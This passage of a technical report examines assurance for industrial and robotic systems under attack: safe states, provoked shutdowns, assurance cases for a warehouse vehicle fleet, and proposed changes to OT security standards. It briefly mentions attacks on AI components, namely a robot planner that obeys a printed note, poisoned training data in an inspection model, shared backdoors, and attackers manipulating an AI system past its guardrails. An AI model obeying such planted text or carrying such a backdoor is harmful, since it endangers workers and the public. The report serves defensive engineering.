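| Stop | Usually safe, except in an exit aisle | Cutting the motors makes it fall, so it has to land first | Closing the feed helps, but the cooling must keep running |
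| Slow down | Shortens the stopping distance | Gives more time to avoid obstacles, but uses up battery | Reduces new heat, though material already inside keeps reacting |
| Restrict a function | It may drive but not lift loads | It may fly but not release its package or leave a set area | Operators may lower the feed rate but not raise it |
| Hand over to a person | Works once the vehicle has stopped | Needs a radio link that the attacker can't block | Works if staff have reliable gauges and enough time |
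| Continue in reduced form | Follows a fixed route at walking pace | Flies home under a basic controller | Runs at low output with fixed settings |

Hovering gives a drone with four minutes of battery left only enough time to find a landing place, so it isn't a safe state. Hobbs and colleagues note that a fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in the air, and that its backup may instead be to fly in a safe circle. The aircraft can keep circling only until its fuel runs out.

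Cutting power to everything would be the worst choice for the reactor, because the cooling pumps would stop while the reaction continued. Its backup should close the feed, open the cooling fully and keep monitoring the temperature. The owner then also has to protect the cooling pumps and their power supply.

Responses can also follow one another. The vehicle could slow down when its two speed sensors disagree, stop if an obstacle is too close, and wait for a worker if the monitor detects a change in its limits. Handing control to a remote driver should come last, because the vehicle would travel 20 metres at full speed if the driver took ten seconds to understand the scene.

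The override can itself cause an accident. Auto GCAS doesn't activate during landing or aerial refuelling, when a sudden climb could be disastrous. Likewise, the vehicle's emergency stop must brake no harder than a tall load can withstand, even though that lengthens the stopping distance.

### Provoked shutdowns

A protection that stops equipment gives attackers a new target. An attacker who can't make the warehouse vehicle hit a person may still be able to stop it by blinding its scanner or leaving a box in the aisle. Suppose an attacker causes one false stop per vehicle per hour in a fleet of 50, and each restart takes a worker ten minutes. The restarts would take more than eight hours of labour every hour, and the warehouse would soon come to a standstill.

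An attacker may already have easier ways to stop a vehicle. An intruder who controls the driving software can do so without involving the monitor, just as the attackers in Poland stopped a steam turbine by putting its PLCs into STOP mode. The monitor adds danger mainly when it gives people without any access a new way to cause a stop, or when one signal can stop many machines. A network command that halts the entire fleet would be especially attractive to attackers, so each vehicle should have its own monitor and stop based on its own evidence.

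The Robot Report's *The Missing Layer in Robot Safety Assurance* (2026), an article sponsored by the security vendor VicOne, also recommends containing the affected part without stopping the fleet unnecessarily. It mentions an experiment in which a single image froze a robot's decision-making. The attack targeted the robot's main controller, so removing the safety monitor would not have prevented it.

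Requiring sensors to agree before the vehicle stops makes false stops harder to provoke but necessary stops easier to prevent. If any one of three independent sensors can stop the vehicle, an attacker has to falsify one to cause a stop and all three to prevent one. If two sensors must agree, falsifying two is enough to do either. Accepting less protection against collisions in return for fewer false stops may be reasonable for a vehicle carrying fragile goods through an empty aisle, but not where people walk.

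The condition for releasing a stop matters as much as the condition that triggers it. If a box blocks the aisle, the vehicle can drive on by itself once both the scanner and the bumper are clear. If the monitor's program has changed, a person should inspect the vehicle first. Treating every stop as a security incident would let an attacker cause a lot of disruption with simple tricks, but releasing every stop automatically would let an attacker keep trying.

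Repeated false stops can also make a worse attack easier. Hobbs and colleagues cite a pilot who thought that a single unnecessary recovery by Auto GCAS would probably lead pilots to turn it off. Warehouse workers who have restarted the same vehicle 20 times may tape over its bumper or bypass its monitor, so the attacker no longer has to defeat that protection. The owner should count overrides and investigate when they become frequent. The vehicle should run only at walking pace while its monitor is off.

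## What evidence would show that a system behaves as intended under attack?

Before 50 of these vehicles drive among people, their owner needs evidence that the monitor would stop them even if an intruder controlled the driving software. No single test can provide that evidence, so an assurance case, like the small one for the waterworks pump, combines several kinds of evidence in one argument and states the doubts that remain.

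### An assurance case for the warehouse fleet

In *Security-Informed Safety*, Netkachova and Bloomfield (2016) divide an assurance case into claims, evidence and arguments. Claims are statements about the system, and a claim that nobody justifies is an assumption. Evidence supports or refutes the claims, and arguments explain why the evidence bears on them. They consider a claim such as "the system is adequately secure" too vague for evidence to support directly, so the writer has to divide it into subclaims that can be checked.

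For the warehouse fleet, the top claim could be that every vehicle obeys its braking rule whenever a person comes too close, which at full speed means within 3.88 metres.

The owner assumes an attacker who controls the neural network, the fleet server and the warehouse network, knows how the monitor works, and can leave signs or objects in the aisles. The owner also assumes the attacker can't open the monitor's locked housing or tamper with monitors at the factory. The factory assumption is the weakest, because the SolarWinds attackers reached their victims through a trusted supplier.

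The argument divides the top claim into six subclaims:

| Subclaim | Evidence | Doubt that remains |
|---|---|---|
| The required separation leaves enough room to stop | A calculation based on the longest of ten measured stops | The floor may be wetter than it was during the tests |
| The scanner detects every person within 3.88 metres | Trials with people standing, crouching and wearing dark clothes | Some material or light may hide a person |
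| The monitor's program follows the braking rule | A mathematical proof | The software that checked the proof may have a fault |
| The attacker can't alter the monitor or block the brakes | A wiring inspection, and attempts by testers who control the neural network | The testers may have missed a route |
| All 50 vehicles match the one that engineers tested | Inspections, and signed reports of the installed software | A supplier may have changed a part without notice |
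| The other five subclaims stay true in use | Monthly brake checks and a review of every change | Brakes can wear out between checks |

The argument also needs a claim that these six cover every way the top claim could fail. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) recommends stating this step explicitly and giving evidence for it. Here, the evidence could come from STPA. The case should record any gap that nobody can close.

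If the owner is 95 percent confident in each of the six subclaims, the doubts could add up to 30 percent, leaving only 70 percent confidence in the top claim. To guarantee 95 percent confidence in the top claim, the average doubt per subclaim would have to stay below about 0.8 percent. Bloomfield and Rushby accept such a sum as a cautious limit, but they mostly prefer ratings such as "high" and "medium" to invented numbers. They cite a study by Graydon and Holloway, who examined 12 proposals for calculating confidence and found that all of them could give implausible results.

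### What attackers change in a safety case

Most of this method comes from safety engineering. Hawkins, Alexander and Kelly (2017), in *From Safety Cases to Security Cases*, report that assurance cases are common in safety but not in security, and see no insurmountable obstacle to adapting them for use there.

A safety case needs substantial adaptation to account for attackers. In *Security-Informed Safety*, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud (2013) examined how attackers would affect an outline safety case for a device such as a smart sensor or a medical infusion pump. The original case covered the design, the supply chain, the owner's configuration and training, and future faults. Adding attackers left the hazards the same, but much of the argument had to change. For example, the case now had to describe the attackers' resources and claim that nobody could use the device to attack other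 systems.

They also added malicious events to the faults the device had to handle in future. Security controls weaken as attackers improve, so a device may need replacing long before it wears out. Attackers can also target the evidence, because a compromised software tool could insert harmful code or be made to leave out a finding. Brake-test results prove very little if the warehouse keeps them on a server the attacker controls.

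Bandur, Lawford and colleagues (2023) found the same problem in a safety case for a coffee cup. One step relied on safe storage to ensure that staff would discard unsafe cups before use. The researchers marked this step "not valid in the face of malicious intent" because somebody could contaminate the cups on purpose.

Access-based security still has a place in such a case. Bloomfield and colleagues use controls from NIST's catalogue, including account management and least privilege, to support the claim that the owner has configured the device correctly. For the warehouse vehicle, the key switch on the monitor would help support the subclaim that the attacker can't alter its limits.

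### A standard for judging the argument

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, applies the safety-case approach to machines that work without human supervision. Underwriters Laboratories published it in April 2020. The third edition came out in March 2023 and added self-driving trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). GlobalSpec lists the standard's scope as including malicious physical acts, software updates and changes in the surroundings.

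UL's autonomous vehicle standard doesn't set a pass mark for safety, according to The Robot Report's *UL publishes first autonomous vehicle drone standard*. "We're not standardizing the product," Phil Koopman of Edge Case Research said in Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. The developer argues that the product is safe, and an independent assessor mainly checks that the argument is complete and that each part is linked to its evidence.

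That assessor can work for the developer. According to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial guide by one of the standard's principal contributors, the developer doesn't have to show the case to outsiders. The assessment report states how far the developer has met the standard's requirements, but not what the case contains. A warehouse owner who receives only this report can't tell what kind of attacker the manufacturer considered, and should ask for at least the case's assumptions and remaining doubts.

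Developers may soon have an example safety case to follow. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a notice posted by the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, announced an April 2026 committee meeting about proposals that included one in an annex.

The standard also covers safety performance indicators, which can test a case's assumptions while the product is in use. UL says the third edition defines these indicators more precisely. For the warehouse vehicle, one indicator could be the number of emergency stops with a deceleration below 2.0 m/s². One such stop would show that the 3.88-metre calculation no longer holds, perhaps before anybody gets hurt.

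### What each kind of evidence can prove

| Evidence | What it can establish | A concrete result | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal verification | A program obeys a rule in every case that the model covers | Engineers formally verified BlueBox, a controller that vetoes commands that would flip a drone | Whether the model matches the machine |
| Simulation | How a modelled system responds to many attacks | A simulated reactor stayed below its pressure limit during attacks that raised no alarm | Whether the real system would respond the same way |
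| Adversarial testing | A particular attack works, or failed when somebody tried it | A printed pattern cut a robot arm's successes from 36 to 6 in 50 trials | Attacks that nobody tried |
| Operating records | How often failures occurred under past conditions | Auto GCAS has saved at least 11 aircraft | Very rare failures and new attacks |
| Device attestation | Which software a device is running | No attestation trial, but a water utility found altered PLC programs by a similar comparison | Whether the approved software behaves well |

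Formal verification uses mathematical proof, so it can cover more cases than any test schedule. For the warehouse monitor, a proof could show that a vehicle approaching a stationary obstacle always stops at least 0.2 metres short, whatever its speed and distance. But the proof assumes a deceleration of 2.0 m/s², and its result may not hold if the vehicle brakes less sharply. If a wet floor halves the deceleration, a vehicle that begins an emergency stop at 2.0 m/s and 1.8 metres from the obstacle hits it at about 1.3 m/s, even though the proof contains no mistake.

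Ross and colleagues say that cost and complexity usually limit formal methods to work that needs the highest assurance. The monitor's short program is much better suited to these methods than a neural network with billions of weights.

A simulation can make a system look more or less vulnerable than it is. Netkachova and Bloomfield recall a 2013 conference presentation in which Hugo Teso used an Android phone to take over an aircraft in a flight simulator. They argue that a proper analysis would show that the simulator was unrealistic and that the attack would fail on certified flight systems. They report no test of their own, so the example supports questioning models more than it supports the claim that aircraft are safe. Anyone who relies on a simulation has to justify how it models the system, its use and its surroundings.

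In Semiconductor Engineering's *Physical AI Takes Functional Safety Cues From Automotive*, David Fritz of Siemens EDA, an engineering software maker, sensibly suggests that after millions of simulated runs, engineers should repeat at least the best, worst and typical cases on the physical machine.

In adversarial testing, one successful attack can refute a claim, but failed attacks don't prove it. If skilled testers control the vehicle's neural network for two weeks and can't reach the monitor, the owner has useful evidence that the route isn't obvious to people with their knowledge and time, but an attacker may have a year to look for it.

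Device attestation lets others check a machine's software. A protected chip in the vehicle calculates a digital fingerprint of the monitor's program, signs it with a secret key and sends it to the owner. The owner compares the fingerprint with that of the approved version. Each request includes a new random number, so an attacker can't reuse an old answer.

Attestation supports the subclaim that all 50 vehicles match the tested one. Bloomfield and colleagues call this "tricky" to establish after small digital changes. Attestation doesn't detect worn brakes or a cheaper scanner. The poisoned bracket-inspection model would also have passed attestation, because the company had approved it.

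### How much operating records can show

Suppose that vehicles fail independently at a constant average rate of *λ* per hour. The probability of no failures in *n* hours is then e^(−*λn*). The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which this probability drops to 5 percent:

e^(−*λn*) = 0.05, so *λ* ≈ 3/*n*

To support a claim of no more than one failure per million hours, the owner needs about 3 million hours without a failure. Fifty vehicles running day and night log 438,000 hours a year, so this takes nearly seven years. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million hours, or almost 11 years. After one year without a failure, the owner can claim only that the rate is no more than one per 146,000 hours, which still allows three failures a year in this fleet.

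Emergency stops provide evidence faster than hours of driving. If 3,000 stops in a row succeed, the owner can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 will fail. At two stops per vehicle per day, the fleet reaches 3,000 stops in a month. But the stops have to resemble those that the claim covers, because 3,000 stops for cardboard boxes provide little evidence that the scanner detects a crouching person.

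The count must also include every failure. Bloomfield and Rushby note that almost any system will eventually pass a given number of tests if its failures are ignored. The evidence should therefore be an unbroken series of successes, with no failures recorded outside that series.

### When an attacker chooses the moment

These calculations treat failures as random. Martyn Thomas (2015) argues in *Cybersecurity in the Safety Life-cycle* that analysts can't assume this when attack is a credible threat, because an attacker may be able to create whatever pattern of unlikely events they need.

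Suppose the vehicle fails to stop in time only if the floor is wet, the load is at its maximum and low sunlight shines into the scanner. If each condition holds for one-thousandth of the time, independently of the others, all three coincide for about one-billionth of the time. The fleet could run for centuries without a failure. But an attacker who knows about the weakness can make the conditions coincide by ordering a maximum load, waiting for low sunlight and wetting the floor.

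The total failure rate has two parts:

*λ* = *r* + *a* × *p*

Here *r* is the rate of random failures, *a* is the number of attacks per hour and *p* is the probability that an attack succeeds. If nobody attacked during the seven years, *a* was zero and the record gives no information about *p*. If attackers then find a method that always works and use it once a month, the fleet has 12 failures a year despite its perfect record.

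Past attacks that failed are only slightly more informative, because attackers drop methods that don't work. If 50 vehicles share a hidden backdoor, they aren't 50 independent trials, since one trigger could affect them all at once. The owner can use operating records to estimate ordinary failures and check assumptions, but confidence in how the system behaves under attack has to come mainly from evidence about what the attacker can't reach or change.

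### When evidence expires

Ross and colleagues call for a reassessment whenever a requirement or an assumption behind a judgement of trustworthiness changes. In a fleet that learns, such a change can happen every week. If the owner installs a newly trained neural network each Monday, each version runs for at most 8,400 hours across the fleet. Even if no failure occurs in that time, the record supports only an upper bound of one failure per 2,800 hours for the network's driving.

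| Change | Evidence that expires | What the owner must repeat | What can remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new driving model | Tests and operating records of the old model | Ordinary and adversarial driving tests | The monitor's proof and wiring inspection |
| A new task, such as carrying taller loads | Stopping tests with the old loads | Hazard analysis and stopping tests | Attestation of unchanged software |
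| A new site | Results that depend on the floor, lighting and layout | Stopping tests and scanner trials | The proof, if its assumptions still hold |
| A newly known attack on the scanner | The assumption that nobody can blind it | Scanner tests using that attack, and a review of every subclaim that relies on the scanner | Brake measurements |

A newly known attack is easier to overlook than the other changes because the vehicle itself stays the same, even though its owner now has less reason to trust it.

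Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a test for old evidence. With *e* for the evidence and *c* for the claim, they compare how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false:

(*P*(*e* given *c*) − *P*(*e* given not *c*)) / (*P*(*e* given *c*) + *P*(*e* given not *c*))

Suppose the claim is that the new driving model keeps emergency exits clear, and the evidence is that the old model passed 1,000 test scenes. Unless the owner knows what the two models have in common, that result is equally likely whether the new model is good or bad. The measure is therefore zero, and the evidence doesn't support the claim. If the new model takes the same test, a good model might have a 95 percent chance of passing and a bad one 20 percent. A pass then scores (0.95 − 0.20) ÷ (0.95 + 0.20), or about 0.65. These probabilities are guesses, but making them lets the owner see when evidence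 would look the same whether the model is good or bad.

### Can the people who build the case judge it fairly?

A team that has spent two years on a warehouse vehicle wants it to pass, so it might test the vehicle's scanner only on people in bright vests and record the results as strong evidence that it detects people. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to read information as support for what one already believes. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that some critics consider it endemic in assurance cases. Outside reviewers are a good defence, but they usually arrive late and only occasionally.

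Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want the team to search for "defeaters" (reasons to doubt the case) and record how it dealt with each. Some defeaters weaken the evidence, such as the discovery that everybody in the scanner trials wore a bright vest. Others contradict the claim, such as a video of a vehicle driving past a crouching worker at full speed. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) gives the example of a hypothetical case for the claim that an AI system posed no risk of harm from novel cyberattacks. A possible defeater was that one part of the case covered only financial harm.

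Such a record makes omissions easier to find, but a biased team can fill it with weak objections and then dismiss them. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) includes personal bias among the doubts a team should examine, though people are poor judges of their own bias. *CoDefeater* (2024) uses language models to help find defeaters, but a longer list of doubts helps only if someone takes them seriously.

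A countercase is more promising because it changes people's goal. A separate team argues that the vehicle is *not* safe, and needs only one strong defeater to succeed. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that a fully independent team may raise irrelevant objections, so they suggest starting from the original case and turning its claims into sources of doubt. They report some success in training engineers and in research projects, but do not report measuring whether these methods reduce bias.

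The warehouse owner could test the reviewers by planting ten known errors in a copy of the case, such as a stopping distance measured on the wrong floor. If the reviewers find only six, they have probably missed some of the real errors too.

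## What would have to change in the OT security standards?

The warehouse owner could demand this kind of evidence in a purchase contract, but a small utility may lack the bargaining power to do so and have to rely on what the standards require of every supplier. The standards already contain some requirements for how a system behaves, but they have large gaps on who sets the limits, how fast the system must react and what happens when its software keeps changing.

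### What IEC 62443 already requires

Part 3-3 of the series, IEC's *Industrial communication networks* (2013), sets technical requirements for a whole control system. Three of them, SR 3.4 to SR 3.6, concern software integrity, input validation and "deterministic output" during an attack. Part 4-2 has matching requirements for individual components. *EN IEC 62443-4-2:2019/prAA:2026* (2026), a draft from the European electrotechnical standards body CENELEC, proposes new wording for these component requirements and states what a product must do to pass. CENELEC wrote the draft to fit the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. It was at the comment stage in February 2026, so the wording may change.

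The input validation requirement obliges a component to check incoming data that could affect its security. CENELEC's examples of what can go wrong include a comma mistaken for a decimal point, a value outside the range for its field, and data that the component treats as an instruction. At the waterworks, the PLC should therefore reject a set point of 900 metres. It will reject 6 metres only if somebody has entered a range that excludes it. If the supplier allows 0 to 20 metres so that the PLC suits any tank, both 6 metres and the false reading of 4.2 metres from the sensor with a board under it are valid.

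The third example could matter a lot for robots. A planner that obeys a printed note on a table treats data as an instruction, and a camera arguably counts as an external interface. But CENELEC's other examples are conventional software attacks, such as malicious database queries, and a product passes if it is resilient against invalid input. A clearly printed note isn't invalid in the way a garbled message is, so a supplier could claim to comply without testing how the robot responds to such notes.

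A test of this requirement can be very narrow. When CIP, an open-source software platform for industrial equipment, was assessed, the assessor sent it malformed messages in four basic network protocols, and it passed. CIP treats deterministic output as not applicable to a platform and leaves it to the companies that build products on CIP. Both decisions are reasonable, but a buyer shouldn't take the result as evidence of how a finished machine will behave.

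The requirement for deterministic output comes closest to behavioural assurance. If an attack prevents normal operation, the component must be able to put its outputs into a predetermined state, such as unpowered, held at the last good value, or set to a fixed value. This makes the output predictable, but someone who knows the process still has to choose a safe state. A bad choice for the tank's inlet valve could itself cause a loss. Suppose the valve holds an inflow of 50 cubic metres an hour while the town's demand drops to 10 at night. The level then rises 40 centimetres an hour, and without the float switch a tank at 4 metres overflows after two and a half hours. If the valve is set to close instead, the tank runs dry after eight hours of normal demand.

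CENELEC's draft sets no time limit for reaching the predetermined state, and the pass criterion is the same at all four security levels. The requirement applies only when the component can't maintain normal operation as its supplier defines it. In the recent American attacks, intruders loaded programs that overrode the safe limits, and a PLC that runs such a program smoothly may still count as operating normally.

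The software integrity requirement is more useful against that attack. A component, or something that supports it, must check stored software and settings, then record and report the results. From Level 2 it must also check where the software and settings came from, and from Level 3 it must send an automatic alert when it detects an attempted unauthorised change. A robot maker could include a neural network's weights in these checks. The checks would not have caught the tampered bracket-inspection model, though, because the company itself had signed it.

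### What NIST's guide covers

NIST's OT guide, SP 800-82, covers similar topics through its overlay of the SP 800-53 catalogue, which includes controls for software integrity, input validation and fail-safe procedures. For fail-safe procedures, an organisation lists the failures it expects and the procedure for each. The waterworks could list "pump running for 60 seconds without flow" with the procedure "cut the motor's power", which is more specific than choosing among output states. But an owner could also complete the list with only power cuts and lost connections.

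The guide also protects intended behaviour by prioritising safety and giving advice on PLC key switches. But it is voluntary outside the US government, so most owners can ignore any of its advice without breaking a rule.

### The December 2025 guidance on AI

CISA published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) jointly with Australia's cyber agency and seven other agencies. The guidance defines security as ensuring properties such as the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and information systems, and it uses "safety" to mean functional safety throughout. Under these definitions, if the waterworks robot misreads a label and puts hypochlorite on the acid rack, that is clearly a safety problem but hard to call a security problem.

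The practical advice is much broader than the definition:

- **Oversight.** Owners should limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved. CISA warns that problems can escalate before operators notice them. Where an AI system changes control logic, owners should add safety thresholds, a second sensor or points at which a person steps in.
- **Testing.** Owners should start on dedicated test equipment, move to more realistic systems that include real hardware, and only then test in production.
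- **Failsafe mechanisms.** Any process that uses AI should be able to return to conventional automation or manual control. Owners should set the performance and safety thresholds at which this happens, and plan how to bypass or replace the AI system.

CISA also advises that large language models "almost certainly" should not make safety decisions in OT. It wants AI decisions logged under an identity separate from those of ordinary users and machines, so an investigator could tell whether the operator or the AI system raised the tank's set point.

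This advice would have prevented or limited several of the failures described earlier. But it sets no response times and doesn't require the failsafe to run on separate hardware. CISA recognises that an attacker may manipulate an AI system into bypassing its guardrails. If the threshold for returning to manual control is a setting on the same computer, the attacker may be able to change that too. The guidance is also voluntary. CISA says current international AI standards mostly concern IT, so an owner who wants a binding text for OT has few options.

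### The April 2026 guidance on zero trust

CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026) is a joint guide with the US Departments of War, Energy and State and the FBI. In the press release, CISA (2026) highlights asset visibility, secure supply chains and access controls, and most of the guide is about access. The most fine-grained control it describes applies to individual data points inside a PLC. For example, an operator's screen could be allowed to write the tank's set point but only read its level. This stops someone at the screen from forging the level, but not from entering a set point of 6 metres.

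The guide goes beyond access in three places, the first of which is detection. CISA distinguishes baseline-based detection, which learns what is normal, from specification-based detection, which defines "the range of valid behaviors" much as a simple safety system does. CISA warns owners to choose a baseline learning period that includes every operating mode. For the tank, a specification could be that the inlet valve is never open while the level is above 4.7 metres.

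The second is change management. A review board should examine how each proposed change, including changes to the security rules, would affect engineering, safety, operations, maintenance and physical limits such as weight and power. For example, a new rule that locks accounts after three wrong passwords would have to pass a safety review before it was applied to the console that stops the pump. Staff should also make a full backup immediately before and after each configuration change.

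The third is physical consequences, which CISA wants owners to include in risk assessments and response plans. An owner may shut the plant down at once and accept the financial loss if intruders reach a safety network, but may keep it running if they reach only a disconnected engineering workstation.

These extensions are real but brief. Specification-based detection gets two bullet points in a 28-page guide, and it only raises an alarm. CISA is understandably cautious about automatic blocking, which could interfere with operators or safety-critical processes. An alarm is enough for a tank that takes hours to overflow, but not for a warehouse vehicle with a margin of only 0.6 seconds.

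### What the IEC is revising

The IEC has a good opportunity to close these gaps because it is rewriting much of the series. In his May 2026 slides, Belliardi lists eleven parts in progress and warns that their numbers and titles may change:

- concepts and overview: 1-1
- owners and service providers: 2-1 on security programmes, 2-3 on patching and 2-4 on service providers
- systems: 3-1 on security technologies and 3-3 on system requirements and security levels
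- products: 4-1 on development and 4-2 on components
- lifecycles and roles: 4-3 and 4-4
- evaluation of service providers: 6-1

Part 3-2, which sets out how owners draw zones and choose target levels, is not on the list.

Belliardi also reports early work on a separate series, IEC 63718, for industrial software agents. He thinks security standards for AI-heavy manufacturing are more urgent than the corresponding safety standards and further behind. He says standards are missing for tests, evaluations, human oversight, and logs that record the reasons for a decision.

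IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2025), published as IEC PAS 62443-1-6, helps owners and service providers apply the existing 62443 series to connected industrial devices, such as a pump sensor that sends its readings straight to a cloud service. It covers roles, risk assessment, the seven foundational requirements and contracts with cloud providers. It refers to existing requirements and identifies gaps for later revisions. It is a publicly available specification, a provisional type of document that the IEC withdraws automatically after four years.

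Its most relevant idea is "trustworthiness", an owner's ability to verify, at the start and continuously afterwards, that a service has all the properties expected of it. Suppose the waterworks rents a cloud service that chooses the tank's set point every hour. The owner can use a certificate to check that the messages come from the right company, but the IEC says the owner also has to authenticate what the service does. The IEC acknowledges that the series does not yet cover trustworthiness and will probably need more work on it.

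### Six possible changes

Official bodies have already recommended some of the changes that behavioural assurance would need. The table separates those recommendations from inferences based on the attacks and experiments described earlier, and lists the part of IEC 62443 that could contain each change.

| Change | Possible place | Recommended by a named body | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of security | 1-1 | NIST: a definition based on unacceptable losses, for systems of any kind | Adding behaviour to the OT standard's concepts |
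| Zones and levels that reflect influence | 3-2, 3-3 | IEC: zones based on functions as well as devices | Levels based on what a service can make equipment do |
| Declared operating envelope | 2-1, 3-3 | CISA: safe operating bounds | A written envelope as a condition of compliance |
| Independent monitor | 3-3, 4-2 | CISA: failsafe mechanisms and thresholds | Separation from the main controller, and a time limit |
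| Control of models and training data | 2-3, 4-1 | CISA: formal review of changes; CISA: data integrity for AI | Applying the formal review to training data |
| Evidence renewed after updates | 2-1, 2-4 | IEC: continuing verification; CISA: repeated validation | A list of the evidence that each update cancels |

### The definition of security

The IEC's draft definition does not clearly cover an authorised engineer who sets the tank to 6 metres. One remedy would be to add a second condition requiring the system to stay free from behaviour outside its authorised limits that could cause an unacceptable loss. Unauthorised access would remain in the definition, so a stranger who only reads the tank level would still breach security.

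NIST's general engineering guide supports this direction with its loss-based definition. *Integrating Functional Safety and Cybersecurity* (2025), a guide from BSI, the British standards body, makes a related point by examining the assumption that defending the network will by itself make safety-critical functions resilient.

A wider definition of security could make security staff responsible for worn bearings and badly chosen pumps. It could also change the meaning of every requirement in the series that uses the word "security", including those in contracts and certificates. The IEC could avoid both problems by keeping the current definition and adding "behavioural assurance" to Part 1-1 as a separate term. Other parts could then require behavioural assurance only where a loss of control would matter. This is less elegant than a single definition, but it is easier to introduce and leaves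 existing certificates intact.

### Zones and security levels

Zones and target levels work well when the dangerous equipment and the computers that command it are together, but less well for the rented cloud service, which may be outside every zone the waterworks has drawn even though it determines how full the tank gets.

The IEC recognises part of this problem in its specification for connected devices. One device may now perform functions that owners used to put in separate zones, and several devices or a cloud service may share a single function. The IEC therefore wants owners to consider virtual as well as physical zones, and suggests that a device with several functions may need its own zone. It also points out that the Purdue model, on which most segmentation is based, was never meant as a security model.

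The standards could require the owner to list everything that can influence a hazardous command, including update servers, training data and cameras. Each item would need the same target level as the equipment it influences, unless an independent barrier limits the effect. If the inlet valve is in a Level 3 zone, the cloud service would also need Level 3. Alternatively, the PLC could reject any set point from the service outside 3 to 4.5 metres. The service could then stay at Level 1, because an attacker who controlled it could not use the set point to overflow or empty the tank.

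A careful owner can do much of this already, since the IEC bases target levels on risk as well as threat. Making it compulsory is harder because influence has no obvious end. The company that labelled the training images influences the robot, and so does the maker of the labelling software. Without barriers, almost everything would end up at the highest level, at great expense. The requirement is practical only if a simple limit close to the equipment can end this chain of influence. The IEC would also have to put the requirement in Part 3-3 or add Part 3-2 to its revision programme.

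### A declared operating envelope

CENELEC's draft has the supplier define normal operation for the deterministic output requirement, and it defines a product's "intended use" as the use for which the supplier designed it. But the supplier of a PLC doesn't know that a tank at a particular plant overflows at 5 metres.

The standards could therefore require the owner to write down the limits of each hazardous process, when they apply, what happens if they are violated and who may override them. For the tank, an entry might read: "The set point must not exceed 4.5 metres. The PLC rejects higher values. Only the chief engineer may change this limit, at the panel, with the key." Suppliers would have to make products that accept such limits and protect them separately from ordinary settings. An auditor could then enter 6 metres and check whether the PLC rejects it.

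CISA supports the basic idea in both guides, referring to safe operating bounds in one and valid behaviours in the other. It also suggests that owners can move software thresholds from set points to anomaly detection as their processes mature. Anomaly detection is better used alongside fixed limits than in place of them, because a slow attack can shift a baseline built from recent data.

Small utilities may object that they don't know their limits and can't afford to have an engineer work them out. The cost depends on the number of limits, so the requirement could start with those that prevent injuries or the interruption of an essential service. At the waterworks, these might be limits on the tank level, the pump's running time without flow and the chlorine dose. An attacker could also learn from the written envelope exactly how far they could go without an alarm, so the owner should protect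 it as carefully as the plant's wiring diagrams.

### An independent monitor with a time limit

The deterministic output requirement permits protection to depend on the component under attack. If an intruder controls the PLC's program, that program may never put the outputs into their predetermined state. The requirement also sets no deadline for doing so.

A stronger requirement would apply to hazards that can develop faster than a person could respond. A separate monitor would have to bring the equipment to the safe state the owner has chosen within a stated time, even while an attacker controls the main controller. The supplier would declare the longest detection, decision and action times, and a tester would measure them.

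For the warehouse vehicle at full speed, 0.6 seconds remain for detection and decision. Consider two suppliers:

| | Supplier A | Supplier B |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.2 s | 0.2 s |
| Decision | 0.1 s, in a processor on the vehicle | 0.7 s, in a cloud service |
| Total | 0.3 s | 0.9 s |
| Result | Passes with 0.3 s to spare | Fails by 0.3 s |

Supplier B could still pass by lowering the vehicle's top speed, which is an advantage of a time limit over a rule that prescribes a certain kind of processor. Testers should take over the driving software, order the vehicle towards an obstacle and use the slowest measured stop.

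CISA's fail-safe recommendations support part of this requirement, as does its warning that AI systems may not meet OT's strict timing needs. Belliardi, speaking for himself, lists fail-safe restarts and voting between systems as matters for standardisation. None of these recommendations includes a monitor with a measured deadline.

Critics could say that a second device adds cost, can itself fail and gives attackers another way to stop production. Many plants already have a safety instrumented system that does the same job, and the standard should let it count if it meets the deadline and an intruder on the control network can't change it. For slow processes, a float switch may be enough to meet the requirement. The cost is higher for a robot maker that now runs everything on one computer, but a single intrusion can also do the most harm in that design.

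### Models and training data

Conventional integrity checks begin once a supplier has a finished file, which is too late to catch tampering like that in the bracket example. A standard could require the supplier to keep a record for every model version, with the data it used, where that data came from, who or what labelled it, the test results and an earlier version to restore. A change to any of these would go through the same review as a change to the program.

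If an investigator later found that one supplier's images were bad from March onwards, the company could use the record to identify every model trained on them and tell every factory that used those models. Without the record, it might have to withdraw all its models. The record alone would not show that cracked brackets had been labelled "sound".

CISA supports much of this. In its AI guidance, it calls for a data integrity programme and protection against poisoned data, and wants vendors to disclose signs that their AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. Its zero trust guide provides for the formal review.

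Such a review could be too slow for models that change often, and CISA recommends continuously refining models with new data. If a company retrains every week and five reviewers spend two hours each on every change, the reviews take 520 hours a year. A workable rule might require only automated tests for routine retraining, and a full review for a new data source, a new task or a failed test. An attacker would then try to make poisoned data look routine, so reviewers should also examine some routine changes at random.

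Suppliers may also refuse to show customers their data, or may lack the records because they built on someone else's model. An independent assessor could inspect confidential records. If a supplier has no records, the standard could require it to say so, and the owner could then rely more on limits outside the model.

### Evidence after updates

CENELEC's draft requires components to accept updates and adds a detailed method for evaluating products. But an evaluation covers only the version evaluated, so weekly updates can make it out of date.

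The standards could require the supplier to state, with each update, which earlier evidence no longer holds. The owner would renew that evidence before returning the system to full operation, or go back to the previous version.

The IEC's idea of continuing trustworthiness is a step towards this, and CISA recommends validating AI models in simulation before deployment and monitoring them afterwards, but neither body specifies which test results an update invalidates. Some of this work is easy to audit. CENELEC distinguishes a "check", a simple comparison by an evaluator, from an "examination", which needs expert analysis. Comparing the monitor's fingerprint with the tested version is a check, while deciding whether old stopping tests still apply to a vehicle with new tyres is an examination, which costs more.

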